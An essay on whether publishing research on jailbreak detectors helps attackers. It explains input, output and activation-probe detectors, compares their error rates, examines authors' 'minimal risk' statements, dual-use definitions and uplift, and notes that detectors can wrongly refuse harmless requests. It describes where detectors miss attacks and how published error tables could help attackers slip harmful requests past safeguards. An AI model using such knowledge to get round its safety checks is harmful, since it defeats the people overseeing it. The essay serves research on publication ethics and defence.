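# Does publishing jailbreak detection research help attackers?

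## Jailbreak detectors and what a paper about one makes public

Developers train language models, the programs that write the replies in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to refuse some requests, such as for help with making chemical weapons or breaking into computers. The training does not hold against every wording, and a jailbreak is an input that someone writes to get the refused help anyway. Some jailbreaks work for only one question, while a universal jailbreak works on the great majority of questions in a field. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) treats universal jailbreaks as the most worrying, because a person without expertise needs detailed and dependable answers at many steps to carry out a long technical process.

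A jailbreak detector is a program that checks an input, an output or a model's internal state for signs of a jailbreak. When it finds one, the product around the model can refuse, stop the answer halfway or pass the exchange on for a closer check. AI companies use detectors with their models, and researchers at companies and universities publish papers on how to build them. People disagree about whether those papers also help attackers, partly because "publishing a detector" can mean anything from describing an idea to letting strangers use the finished program.

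### Why refusal training is not enough

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) write in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that current methods of training a model to refuse are not robust enough. Outside testing supports this. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, though they are getting harder to find in some models. According to Computer Weekly, the time AISI's testers needed rose from minutes to several hours across model generations.

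Sharma and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, measured how much protection detectors add to refusal training. They assembled jailbreak attempts aimed at chemical-weapons questions and kept only those that drew harmful answers from a model without safety training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, blocked 14% of these attempts through refusal training alone. Adding detectors on its inputs and outputs raised the share blocked to 95%.

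A separate detector is also easier to keep current. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, compare detectors to antivirus software, which has to keep up with new attacks. They trained one detector on the first month of a ten-month collection of jailbreaks and ordinary chats and did not update it. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. Retraining a detector every week is practical, but a large language model is slow and expensive to retrain, so its refusals often lag months behind the newest jailbreaks.

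### Where detectors sit, and the main kinds

*SoK*, a survey of the field by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), sorts detectors by whether they act before the model processes the request, while it does so, or after it has produced an answer. An input detector can block a request before the model spends any computing on it, but it can check only the request. An output detector checks the text that the user would receive. The output detector of Sharma and colleagues produces a new score after every token (a word or piece of a word) and cuts the answer off once the score gets too high, so an honest user can still watch the text appear. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Anthropic system that checks the answer together with the request, because some answers make sense only in light of the question. A detector that acts while the model is processing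 text can use the model's activations, which are the long lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token.

The fine-tuned text classifier is the oldest of the three designs in common use. Its builders take a fairly small network already trained on ordinary language, show it thousands of texts labeled "attack" or "harmless", and adjust it until its output matches the labels. The resulting classifier only gives each text a numerical score. It takes little compute to run, and it works with any language model because it needs only the text. Meta's PromptGuard is a widely used example.

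A guard model is a detector that is itself a language model. It can read a whole conversation along with a description of what counts as harm, and developers often release guard models for others to run. In *Granite Guardian*, Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024) present IBM's open-source guard model of the same name, which comes in versions with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). It checks prompts and responses for a list of risks, including jailbreaking in prompts, and answers yes or no with a confidence figure. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are guard models too. Sharma and colleagues wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content, had a language model generate training examples from it, and fine-tuned versions of Claude on the result. Kramár and colleagues note that checking every exchange with a guard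 model as capable as the model it protects could double the computing cost.

A probe works on activations instead of text. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

s = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b the constant and σ the squeezing function. For a text of many tokens, the probe has to combine the results, for example by averaging them. The probe adds very little computation because the protected model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter guard model. But running a probe requires access to the model's activations, which outsiders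 don't have when the model is available only through a company's service.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

The number s is the score. The detector's operator picks a threshold, and the detector flags everything that scores above it; the yes or no that results is the verdict. Two rates describe how good the verdicts are. The detection rate is the number of jailbreaks the detector flags divided by the number of jailbreaks in the test set, and whatever it does not flag makes up the miss rate. The false-alarm rate is the number of harmless inputs it flags divided by the number of harmless inputs in the test set. (In the technical literature these go by the names true-positive, false-negative and false-positive rate.)

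Neither rate means much alone. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, ran several detectors on a pool of about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. One text classifier, from the company Deepset, flagged 99.8% of the attacks, which sounds excellent until one learns that it also flagged 82.4% of the harmless prompts. Fomin's results for three other detectors, one of each kind, show how the rates move with the type of input and with the threshold:

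| Detector in Fomin's test | Jailbreaks flagged | Plainly harmful requests flagged | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 (text classifier) | 48.5% | 36.7% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard (guard model) | 28.9% | 97.4% | 3.0% |
| Fomin's probe, threshold 0.5 | 71.2% | 69.7% | 6.8% |
| Fomin's probe, threshold 0.9 | 59.5% | 64.7% | 3.7% |

Raising the probe's threshold nearly halves the false alarms but lowers the jailbreak detection rate by about twelve percentage points. Choosing a threshold means deciding which mistake is worse. Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds using a weighted error that counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. Sharma and colleagues set limits on false alarms, then chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits.

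A detection rate also depends on the test set as much as on the detector. Fomin trained probes in the usual way, with training and test prompts from the same datasets, and then again with one whole dataset held out of training each time. A randomly chosen attack outscored a randomly chosen harmless prompt 99.6% of the time under the usual test, but 91.2% of the time under the stricter one. The probes had partly learned to recognise the datasets. So a figure such as "95% detection" in an abstract is best read as 95% of the jailbreaks tested, a rate that may not hold for new ones.

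### An invented detector

A hypothetical paper describes a linear probe on one middle layer of a chat model with public weights. In a test on 1,000 jailbreaks and 10,000 harmless requests, the probe flagged 950 of the jailbreaks and 100 of the harmless requests, for a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%.

The invented probe's 5% miss rate at a 1% false-alarm rate is unremarkable. Piet and colleagues found that, at the same false-alarm rate, PromptGuard missed 13.1% of the jailbreaks in their collection, while a detector they retrained continuously missed 0.2%.

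In a product, however, a 1% false positive rate is high. Suppose 100 of a million requests are jailbreaks. The probe flags about 95 of them, along with about 10,000 harmless requests. A company that refused every flagged request would therefore refuse about 100 harmless ones for each jailbreak it stopped. This is why real systems often use a probe only as a first filter. Cunningham and colleagues tried such a system on live Claude traffic in December 2025. A probe screened all the traffic and sent about 5.5% of it to a guard model. The system then used both scores to decide whether to refuse, and it refused in 0.05% of cases.

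### What the invented probe's paper could disclose

The authors of the invented probe have choices about how much to make public. From least to most, a reader could get:

1. The idea: the knowledge that this model's activations separate jailbreaks from ordinary requests well enough to build on.
2. The features used: which layer and which tokens the probe works from.
3. The training sources: which collections of jailbreaks and harmless text it learned from, and by subtraction which it did not.
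4. The error table: how often it misses and how often it raises a false alarm on each type of input.
5. The code: the means to train a similar probe without writing the software.
6. The weights and threshold: the probe itself, to run in private as often as the reader likes.
7. A live scoring service: a score for any text on request, with no need for hardware or for the chat model.

The items are ordered by how little work they leave the reader, which is only a rough guide to how much the reader learns. In *SoK*, another survey, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) classify attackers by their access to a model. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs, grey-box access adds limited signals such as probabilities, and white-box access covers the model's parameters and design. The same terms fit detectors, and the sixth item gives white-box access. The seventh, on its own, gives black-box access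 if the service returns a verdict, or something closer to grey-box access if it returns the score. What an attacker can learn from either is a separate dispute.

An error table can be more informative than the headline rate. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts but 6.7% of harmless questions about computer security. Its miss rate ranged from 2.4% on one set of jailbreaks to 42.5% on another. Developers can use such a table to decide where more training data would help, but any reader can also use it to find the probe's weaknesses.

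Papers differ in which of these details they publish. Fomin, who expects defenders to gain far more than attackers, names the layer and token, lists the 18 datasets, reports errors for each dataset and releases the code, but withholds the trained probes. A reader with suitable hardware could probably rebuild something very close to those probes, because the datasets are public and the main training procedure gives the same result each time it runs on the same data. IBM went further and released the working Granite Guardian models. Sharma and colleagues describe their general method and state in a footnote that they omit certain details to keep the system secure.

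### The paper, the artefacts and the running detector

Everything on the list belongs to the paper or to the artefacts released with it, such as code, data, weights or a scoring service. A detector at work in a product is separate, though people often argue about all three as if they were the same thing. The paper is a fixed text about tests its authors ran at a certain time. Other people can run the artefacts, change them or build on them. The operator of a product's detector can retrain it, change its threshold or put another detector behind it without telling anyone.

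Some detectors described in papers differ more than others from the ones used in products. The probes that Kramár and colleagues evaluate are research probes for requests about cyber attacks. Their findings informed the probes Google put into Gemini, but the two sets are not necessarily identical. Anthropic's first prototype, which outside testers attacked for an estimated 3,000 hours or more, refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so it could not have gone into a product. The later version that Sharma and colleagues describe in the same paper raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. The surrounding software matters too. During the prototype's trial, one report looked at first like a universal jailbreak, but the team traced it to a mistake in how they had deployed the system, not to the classifier.

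A small company can download an open guard model and put it in front of its chatbot with the default settings. The running detector then matches the published description and the released weights, and the company may not have the staff to change it.

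## The claim that detection papers carry minimal risk

Authors who publish a jailbreak detector often add a few sentences about risk near the end of the paper, and some conclude that their work gives attackers little or nothing. The exact wording matters because this is usually the only place where authors defend the decision to publish.

### What authors write

Fomin states the claim almost as plainly as possible in his ethics statement, where he writes that his experiments train classifiers "to detect malicious content, not to generate it", and that he introduces no new attack methods. He says he reports the weaknesses of existing detectors to motivate stronger defences, not to help anyone evade them. He also cites his threat model (his assumptions about who the attacker is and what the attacker can access), in which the defender runs the classifier and the attacker does not.

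Fomin is more guarded in a separate section on potential risks. He grants that attackers could in principle use his main finding, that detectors do worse on datasets they did not train on, but judges that it "does not substantially aid attackers". He argues that attackers already get past detectors in practice, and that a blind spot of this sort is "harder to exploit than to discover empirically". He seems to mean that an attacker would learn more from trial and error than from his statistics.

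*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) deals with models that accept images as well as text. Its detector works from the model's activations, as a probe does, and measures whether a new input lies closer to known jailbreaks or to known harmless requests. The authors call their research "strictly defensive" and explain that they introduce no "new attack vectors or datasets of harmful prompts". Two paragraphs later they concede that adversaries could study any public research on safety mechanisms and devise more sophisticated attacks to get around it. They believe that the benefit of sharing a strong defence "outweighs this risk", though they put no figure on either side. (They also raise a harm that has nothing to do with attackers: a detector that wrongly flags harmless requests can amount to unintended censorship.)

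What authors withhold is also some evidence of what they believe. Sharma and colleagues omitted details for security, which they would have had little reason to do if they thought a full description carried no risk. Fomin withheld his trained probes, which fits his view that the risk is small but would make little sense if he thought there was none.

### The argument and its unstated premise

Put in order, the reasoning behind such statements runs like this:

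1. A detector outputs judgements, not harmful text.
2. The paper gives no attack instructions.
3. Research that neither produces harmful text nor gives attack instructions adds negligibly to misuse.
4. So the risk of publishing the paper is minimal.

Fomin's ethics statement contains premises 1 and 2. The paragraph in the image-and-text detector paper that describes the work as defensive contains premise 2. Neither passage contains premise 3, which authors usually leave for the reader to fill in.

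The conclusion depends on it, though. Premises 1 and 2 are about two things missing from a paper, which anyone can check by reading it. The conclusion is about what other people will be able to do afterwards. Suppose a consumer magazine tests burglar alarms and prints which models fail to detect an opened window. The magazine doesn't sell crowbars or teach burglary, but burglars may still find the results useful, unless they already knew them.

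A definition from a recent detection paper makes the gap easier to see. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DoubtProbe*, present a detector for text models and describe the attacker's aim in one line. The attacker wants a request that makes this probability as large as possible:

P(the detector passes the request and the model's answer is harmful)

By the ordinary rules of probability, that equals

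P(pass) × P(harmful answer, given a pass)

Suppose an attacker's requests get past a detector 5% of the time, and 60% of those draw a harmful answer, so 3% of all requests succeed. If a paper helps the attacker raise the 5% to 10% and nothing else changes, 6% of requests succeed, twice as many as before, even though the paper contains no harmful text or attack instructions. This can't happen if Premise 3 is true, since such papers would then hardly change the chance of getting past a detector. That assumption may well be true of most papers, but authors have to support it with evidence about attackers and what they can use.

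Premise 1 holds, but it is best read as a claim about what the detector outputs, because the detector of Yin and colleagues does write text while it works. It turns each request into a structured summary, rebuilds the request from the summary alone, and checks whether anything important was lost. The user never sees the rebuilt request, and the detector outputs only Pass or Block.

Premise 3 covers a very mixed group of publications. A paper on the invented probe satisfies premises 1 and 2 if it presents only the idea that such a probe works, and it still satisfies both if it comes with the error table, the weights and a live scoring service. The argument leads to the same conclusion in all of these cases, so it is probably too coarse for at least some of them.

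Some authors give other reasons where their argument needs premise 3. Fomin published to motivate stronger defences, but attackers who read the paper have their own purposes. His threat model specifies who ran the classifier in his tests, but anyone can use the released code to train a similar one. Similarly, Yin and colleagues assume an attacker who can send requests and see the final outcome but cannot look inside the detector. That assumption is normal in a test, but it doesn't establish what an attacker gains from reading about the design. Their tests with adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account, come closer to addressing that question.

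Fomin does argue for something like premise 3 in his section on potential risks, where he says that attackers already evade detectors and would gain little from his statistics. Whether this argument works depends on what attackers know without the paper, but it is the right kind of reason because it concerns attackers rather than the paper's contents.

### How often authors make the claim

In *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) studied how researchers write about risk in a neighbouring field, natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. They searched the ACL Anthology, an archive of NLP research papers, for "security" together with terms for particular kinds of attack. They left out the words "attack" and "defense" to avoid biasing the results. They then selected papers by title, checking the abstract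 when the title was unclear. This gave them 80 peer-reviewed papers published from 2019 to 2024, which they estimate was at least 35% of the security papers at the field's main conferences.

The papers deal with three kinds of attack. An adversarial attack makes small changes to a text so that a classifier mislabels it. A backdoor attack alters a model's training so that a hidden trigger, such as a rare word, later changes the model's behavior. A data reconstruction attack recovers private text from a model or from the numbers it computes. The search terms did not include jailbreaks, so the survey can show only what researchers working on similar problems usually do.

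Lent and colleagues labelled each paper as attack, defence or both, using only its title and abstract. To find out whether a paper discussed ethics, they first looked for an ethics section, then checked the sections on broader impacts, conclusions and limitations and the introduction, and finally searched the whole text for words beginning with "ethic". They found no discussion of ethics in 41 of the 80 papers. They searched for mentions of misuse in much the same way and found them in 37% of the papers. None of the 80 discussed dual use, which means that something can serve both legitimate and harmful ends.

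They also published their labels for every paper, which makes it possible to count attack and defence papers separately:

| Main contribution | Papers | No discussion of ethics | Some mention of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 44 | 21 (48%) | 19 (43%) |
| Defence | 30 | 18 (60%) | 7 (23%) |
| Both | 6 | 2 (33%) | 4 (67%) |

Defence papers mention misuse about half as often as attack papers. Differences in subject could explain part of the gap, since all seven defence papers that mention misuse are about backdoors. But the gap remains among papers on backdoors, where 7 of 16 defence papers and 11 of 15 attack papers mention misuse. These groups are so small that the exact percentages don't mean much.

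Lent and colleagues report that claims of risk-free research came more often from defence papers, but they give no count. The five papers they cite as examples of authors seeing little or no risk in their own work are all defence papers. For one of these, a 2023 backdoor defence by Liu and colleagues, they record no discussion of ethics in their table. So the 41 papers without such a discussion may include a few whose authors deny any risk in a single line.

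In two of the remaining examples, Lent and colleagues paraphrase the claim. They cite *ONION* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2020) for the view that the public is unlikely to misuse a defence, and *WeDef* (Jin, Wang and Shang, 2022) for the stronger view that misuse is impossible. *WeDef* presents a method for finding tampered examples in training data, and its conclusion names a class of backdoor attacks against which the method will not work. Other researchers need to know this, but it might also help an attacker, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody could misuse the work.

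Li, Mekala and colleagues (2021), in *BFClass*, make the boldest claim of the group. Their method looks for backdoor triggers and removes the tampered training examples. They write that it is "ethically on the right side of spectrum" and "has no potential for misuse", because they carried out the attacks on two public datasets and defended against them successfully. This is good evidence that the defence works, but it has no bearing on what an attacker could learn from reading about it. The method removed more than 95% of the tampered examples, so it can leave a few behind, and they hope to explore "sneakier backdoor attacks" next.

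Two defence papers in the sample warn that attackers could exploit what they publish. *RAP* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) separates tampered inputs from clean ones while the model is in use, so it is closer to a jailbreak detector than methods that only clean training data are. According to Lent and colleagues, it acknowledges that bad actors could study the defence in order to sidestep it. *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023) releases its code and data and warns that "we may expose our method to attackers, who may discover its weaknesses". It does not say that the benefit makes up for this.

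These researchers all built defences against the same kind of attack and published within about three years of each other, but they disagree about whether a published defence can help an attacker at all. Their defences differ in design, so the answer may vary, but the researchers give too few reasons for a reader to tell. Lent and colleagues take the disagreement as a sign that the field has no shared view of which harms its research might cause.

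### Three conclusions that sound alike

"Minimal risk" can mean several things. Let H be the harm that a publication adds by helping attackers, and B the harm that it prevents by helping defenders, both estimated before publication. An author could then conclude any of the following:

- **No risk:** H = 0.
- **Small risk:** H is above zero but below some low level.
- **Risk outweighed by benefit:** H is smaller than B.

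A single realistic way for an attacker to use a detection paper disproves the claim that it carries no risk. An author who claims the risk is small has to estimate the expected harm and say how much harm counts as small. An author who claims the benefit outweighs the risk has to estimate the benefit too.

A small risk can still outweigh the benefit. If nobody adopts a detector and nobody learns from the paper, the benefit is close to zero, and even a slight gain for attackers makes publication a net loss. A large risk can also be worth taking for a larger benefit. Showing that a paper helps attackers only a little is therefore not enough to show that publishing it was right.

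The statements quoted or described above support different conclusions:

| Statement | What the authors claim | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Li, Mekala and colleagues | No potential for misuse | No risk |
| Jin, Wang and Shang, as Lent and colleagues describe them | Misuse is impossible | No risk |
| Qi and colleagues, as Lent and colleagues describe them | Misuse is unlikely | Small risk |
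| Fomin, ethics statement | Detects and does not generate; no new attacks | Small risk, if premise 3 is true |
| Fomin, potential risks | Little help to attackers, far more to defenders | Small risk, and outweighed by benefit |
| *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection* | Adversaries could study it; the benefit is greater | Outweighed by benefit |
| Yang and colleagues, as Lent and colleagues describe them | Bad actors could study the defence | None of the three |
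| Li, Wu and colleagues | Attackers may find weaknesses | None of the three |

*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection* shows how easily readers can confuse claims of no risk, small risk and net benefit. The paper's concession about adversaries rules out reading "strictly defensive" as a claim of no risk. The paper never says how large the risk is, so it doesn't claim that the risk is small either. It claims only that sharing the defence does more good than harm, and it bases this on the belief that sharing makes AI more secure overall.

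The claims of no risk in the table date from 2021 and 2022, and both recent jailbreak papers concede that attackers could make some use of the work. Two papers are far too few to prove that researchers have changed what they usually claim. They do suggest that critics should focus on the claims that the risk is small and that the benefit is greater, because careful authors no longer claim that there is no risk.

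### The forms that prompt these statements

Authors rarely write about risk unprompted. In 2020, NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, began requiring a statement of each paper's "potential broader impact", including ethical aspects and consequences for society. The organisers told authors to discuss "both positive and negative outcomes".

Albert, Delano and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial for Good?*, studied what authors in one field did with that instruction. They searched the titles of the 1,918 papers the conference accepted that year for words such as "adversarial", "robust" and "attack", and checked the 154 results by hand. That left 91 papers on attacking machine-learning models or defending them. All four researchers read each of the 16 papers that the conference had singled out for distinction, and two read each of the others. They discussed any disagreements until they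 agreed.

Of the 91 papers, 88 had an impact statement. In the other three, the authors said their work was theoretical or had no foreseeable consequences for society. In 58 of the 88 statements, the authors mainly repeated the paper's conclusions or plans for future work. In 43, they named no negative impact, although the conference had explicitly asked for negative outcomes. The most common concern among the rest, raised in 23 statements, was security, usually that adversaries might use published attacks.

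Albert and colleagues also checked each statement for the assumption that attackers are bad and defenders are good. They found it in 38 statements, found it rejected in 8, and could not tell in the other 42. This assumption may help explain why premise 3 so often goes unstated. If defenders are good, a paper that helps them can look harmless from the start, so nobody asks who else might read it. Albert and colleagues themselves reject the assumption, because people sometimes fool a facial recognition system to protect their own privacy. They did not count attack and defence papers separately, so their figures cannot show whether defence papers were more likely to leave out negative impacts.

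The wording of a question can let a detection paper through even when its authors answer honestly. In 2023 Kaffee and colleagues proposed a checklist on misuse for researchers in language technology. Lent and colleagues reproduce three of its questions, which ask whether anything the researchers create could:

- serve a military application;
- harm or oppress people, particularly marginalised groups;
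- manipulate people, for example by spreading disinformation.

Lent and colleagues object that in security research the answer will typically be yes, so the questions do not help security researchers deal with misuse. But researchers who publish a jailbreak detector might reasonably answer no to all three, because the questions cover what someone could do with the detector and not what someone could learn from the paper about getting past it.

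Fomin's paper hints that authors say more about risks under a heading that names them, though one paper proves little. Under "Ethics Statement", he reassures readers that his classifiers generate nothing and that he introduces no new attacks. Under the next heading, "Potential Risks", he names a specific way attackers could use his finding and explains why he thinks it would not help them much.

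## What dual use means for a tool that only defends

Questions about misuse usually concern what somebody could do with what a researcher built. A detection paper can also lead to harm even when the detector works as intended. The common definitions of dual use differ on whether such harm counts, so people can agree on the facts about a paper and still disagree about whether it is dual use.

### Two routes to harm

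Some tools do damage when people misuse them, which means using them against the purpose their makers intended. Lent and colleagues give the example of remote desktop software, which support staff use to repair a customer's computer from a distance. Intruders use the same software to keep access to a network they have broken into.

Knowledge can cause harm without anyone misusing a tool. In *Information Hazards*, a catalogue of the ways true information can cause harm, the philosopher Bostrom (2011) points out that a burglar is more likely to succeed if he knows where people keep their money and when they will be home. This knowledge weakens the household's protection even though the burglar has not misused anything that belongs to it. We can call this route to harm exposure.

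Misuse means someone runs the detector for a harmful purpose, while exposure means an attacker tries to get past a detector that its rightful operator is still running. Released weights make this distinction slightly less clear, because an attacker who downloads a probe and runs it privately is using the tool. But the probe's scores do no harm by themselves. They matter only if that probe, or a similar one, protects a product the attacker wants to abuse, so the harm still comes through exposure.

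### What the definitions cover

The traditional definition of dual use comes from export control, the rules on which goods a company may sell abroad. EUR-Lex's *dual use export controls*, a summary on the European Union's legal website, defines dual-use items as those, including software and technology, that can serve both civil and military purposes. The definition in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2016)616* also includes items that could help someone make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. According to the University of Manchester's *Who decides what is classed as dual use*, classification depends only on an item's technical specifications, not on what the buyer plans to do with it.

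A jailbreak detector easily meets the civil-and-military definition because an army could put one in front of its own chatbot, but that use has nothing to do with attackers. A fraudster who gets past the detector in a bank's chatbot has no military purpose, so the definition doesn't cover what he gains from a paper. Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) similarly object in *Thorny Roses* that the European definition fits only some projects in language technology.

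*Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026) quotes a common, broader definition of dual use, in which a technology has a good or at least harmless main purpose and a potentially harmful secondary use that its developers did not intend. This definition doesn't require a military use, but it still requires a harmful use of the technology itself.

A United States Government (2024) policy on risky biological research went further. It defined dual use research as research conducted for legitimate purposes that produces knowledge, information, technologies or products that "can be utilized for benevolent or harmful purposes". The definition covers exposure because it lists knowledge separately from technologies and products.

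The same policy singled out experiments likely to weaken a protection by making a pathogen harder to detect with standard tests, more resistant to treatment or able to disrupt existing immunity. These experiments are only partly comparable to detection papers because they change the pathogen, which is closer to writing a new jailbreak than to describing a detector. A paper that only reported which infections a diagnostic test misses would probably not count as such an experiment. A new American policy replaced this one in July 2026 and still lists "facilitating evasion of detection", according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026).

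Kaffee and colleagues surveyed researchers in language technology about a draft definition of dual use for their field. Of the 48 people who completed the survey, 56% agreed with the draft, though most found it too vague. The final version defines dual use as "the malicious reuse of technical and research artefacts that were developed without ...". Because the reuse must be malicious, the definition excludes unintended side effects, such as translation software that works less well for one gender. It also excludes work whose main use is harmful.

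Malicious reuse is only one way that publishing a detector can help attackers. *Thorny Roses* gives code, data and models as examples of artefacts, so an attacker who runs a released detector to prepare a jailbreak is reusing an artefact maliciously. But an attacker who reads an error table and notes where the detector does badly isn't reusing anything in the ordinary sense, unless the paper's text also counts as an artefact. The checklist that accompanies the definition leaves out this case too.

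In the same field, Hovy and Spruit (2016) had earlier defined dual use as the unintended consequences of research. Kaffee and colleagues object that this leaves out malicious reuse. *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation* (2025), a report on a survey of researchers, nevertheless treats Hovy and Spruit's definition as the broader of the two and adopts it. The older definition is broader for exposure, because a detector's developers do not intend to help attackers. But it also covers almost any other side effect, so it is less useful for telling one kind of harm from another.

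Bostrom's notion needs neither a tool nor a reuse. An information hazard is a risk from spreading "(true) information that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". He calls it an enemy hazard when the information makes an adversary stronger. He also separates hazards by what people pass on, and three of his categories fit detection papers well:

- **Data hazard:** specific details create the risk, as an error table might.
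- **Idea hazard:** a general idea is enough, such as the knowledge that a certain kind of detector works.
- **Attention hazard:** the publication draws notice to something already known, such as a familiar weakness that defenders have begun to worry about.

The last of these is awkward for defenders because, as Bostrom observes, the better they concentrate on their greatest weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions may be to an adversary who would otherwise have to search for those weaknesses. But he doesn't try to measure how common or serious such harms are, or weigh them against the benefits of information. Calling a paper an information hazard is therefore not by itself an argument against publishing it.

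| Definition | What must be open to harmful use | Covers misuse? | Covers exposure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil and military use | An item, software or technology | Only military or weapons uses | No |
| Good main use, harmful secondary use | A technology | Yes | Doubtful |
| Benevolent or harmful purposes (2024 policy) | Knowledge, information, technologies or products | Yes | Yes |
| Malicious reuse | An artefact made without harmful intent | Yes, if deliberate | Only if the attacker reuses an artefact |
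| Information hazard | True information | Yes, if information makes the misuse possible | Yes |

### Uplift and risk

Uplift is how much more an attacker can do with a publication than without it. One way to write it is

U = A(with the paper) − A(without the paper)

where A is the number of successful attacks that one would expect over some period, such as a year. The comparison is with a world in which the authors never published, and attackers in that world still have everything else they know. Someone who learns a new fact from the paper but can do nothing more with it has gained no uplift.

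Risk also depends on how bad each success is. If L is the average harm from each extra successful attack, then the harm from helping attackers is

H = U × L

A paper can therefore give some uplift and still carry little risk. The 2024 American policy similarly distinguished dual use research in general from "dual use research of concern", a label it reserved for work that experts could reasonably expect to enable harm with little or no modification, and on a scale that poses a significant threat.

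### Four cases

A burglar-alarm manual explains where to mount the sensors, which areas they cover and how long the owner has to enter the code. Owners need this information, but it also helps burglars, so the manual is dual use. Publishing it is not very risky, because a burglar still has to find a house with that model and work out where the owner put the sensors, and each success harms one household.

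**A published list of what airport scanners miss** could help airports demand better machines, but it could also help smugglers choose what to carry, so publishing it is dual use. It is also very risky if many airports have the same scanners and need years to replace them, because one successful smuggling attempt could kill hundreds of people. Since nobody in this case has misused a scanner, the malicious-reuse definition applies only if the list itself counts as an artefact. This leaves it uncertain whether the definition covers the most dangerous of the four publications.

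**A detector that nobody deploys.** Researchers publish the invented probe with its error table and weights, but no company uses it. Under the 2024 policy's wording, the paper would be dual use if the knowledge in it could serve a harmful purpose, whether or not anyone has a chance to use it that way. The uplift and the risk from attackers are both zero as long as there is no such detector to get past. That would change if somebody deployed the probe later, or if what attackers learned from it also worked against other detectors. The second is realistic, since the research probes of Kramár and colleagues informed the ones in Gemini.

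In this case the paper is the same, but a company has put the probe in front of its large chatbot product without announcing it. Neither the authors nor the attackers know. Some attackers try what they learned from the paper anyway, and it works. If they send 10,000 harmful requests a year and the paper raises their success rate from 3% to 6%, they get 300 more harmful answers. Publication is now dual use by the uplift test, and it is risky if those answers are dangerous enough.

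The paper was the same in the last two cases, but the uplift rose from zero to 300 successful requests. A paper's text alone isn't enough to judge its risk, which depends partly on who runs the detector and what it protects. The authors may not know either of these things when they write their risk statement.

A later announcement by the company would have its own effects. Attackers would learn which paper to read from a single sentence naming the probe, even though it would contain no technical detail. The sentence would also help users whose harmless requests the company had refused, because they could find out what had flagged those requests and check the probe's known error rates.

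### A detector turned on political speech

A detector can also do harm by working well for the wrong operator. If a guard model uses a written description of forbidden content, a government could replace the description of dangerous requests with one of lawful criticism of its ministers, then use the verdicts to block messages or identify the people who wrote them. A text classifier would have to be retrained on new examples, but the released code could make that easier.

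Researchers in language technology have worried about such uses for years. The *Ethics Whitepaper* (2024), a guide to research on large language models, cites Hovy and Spruit's warning that language technology could serve censorship and endanger the anonymity of political dissidents. In the survey by Kaffee and colleagues, respondents named surveillance and censorship among the harms their own areas of work could cause. These are possible harms, not documented cases of someone converting a jailbreak detector for surveillance or censorship.

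The same thing can happen to categories created for other helpful purposes. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which examines teams of people and robot swarms in disaster response, warns that a classification made for rescue work may become an indicator of a security threat. The European export rules also recognise a danger beyond military use, since according to EUR-Lex they include controls meant to stop people from using cybersurveillance technology to violate human rights.

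Censorship of this kind is misuse rather than evasion, because the detector flags the text its new operator wants flagged and harms the people who wrote it. In evasion, the detector fails to flag a harmful request. This censorship also differs from the accidental censorship that *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection* mentions, because the censor has chosen the target.

This difference affects decisions about what to publish. Withholding a detector's code and weights could make it harder to convert into a censor, but publishing its weaknesses could help people get lawful speech past a censor built from it. If the detector stops dangerous requests, publishing the same weaknesses could help the people it ought to stop. Bostrom allows for this when he notes that information about a criminal's whereabouts is a hazard from the criminal's point of view, though it may be good for the police to have it.

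State censorship also reveals a problem with the malicious-reuse definition. Kaffee and colleagues' definition of harm focuses on violence. They distinguish this from "sanction", meaning violence that those in power regard as justified, such as a government penalty for breaking a rule. Read literally, the definition could leave out a government that punishes speech under its own laws, even though their checklist includes surveillance by government institutions.

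### Dual use as uplift to attackers

From here on, a detection paper is dual use if it gives attackers uplift, whatever its authors intended. "Attackers" means people trying to get harmful requests past a detector, so it excludes someone who evades a censor to publish lawful criticism. A paper that could help only censors is not dual use in this sense, but it may still do harm, which anyone deciding whether to publish it has to consider separately.

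This definition focuses on the disputed point about detection papers. Critics mainly worry about exposure, but the argument that a detector writes no harmful text and its paper teaches no attack mostly addresses misuse.

Authors have to judge uplift before they publish, when nobody can observe it. The 2024 American policy offers a workable standard, although it applied only to the life sciences. It counted an outcome as "reasonably anticipated" if people with the relevant expertise would generally expect it to have more than a trivial chance of happening. They did not have to be confident it would happen, but highly unlikely outcomes did not count.

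## Does it matter that a detector generates no text?

A detector outputs judgements and no harmful text, so premise 1 of the argument for minimal risk is true. But attackers who already have many jailbreaks don't need more text as much as they need to know which ones will work, and a detector's verdicts give them part of that information.

### How a judgement helps someone who is searching

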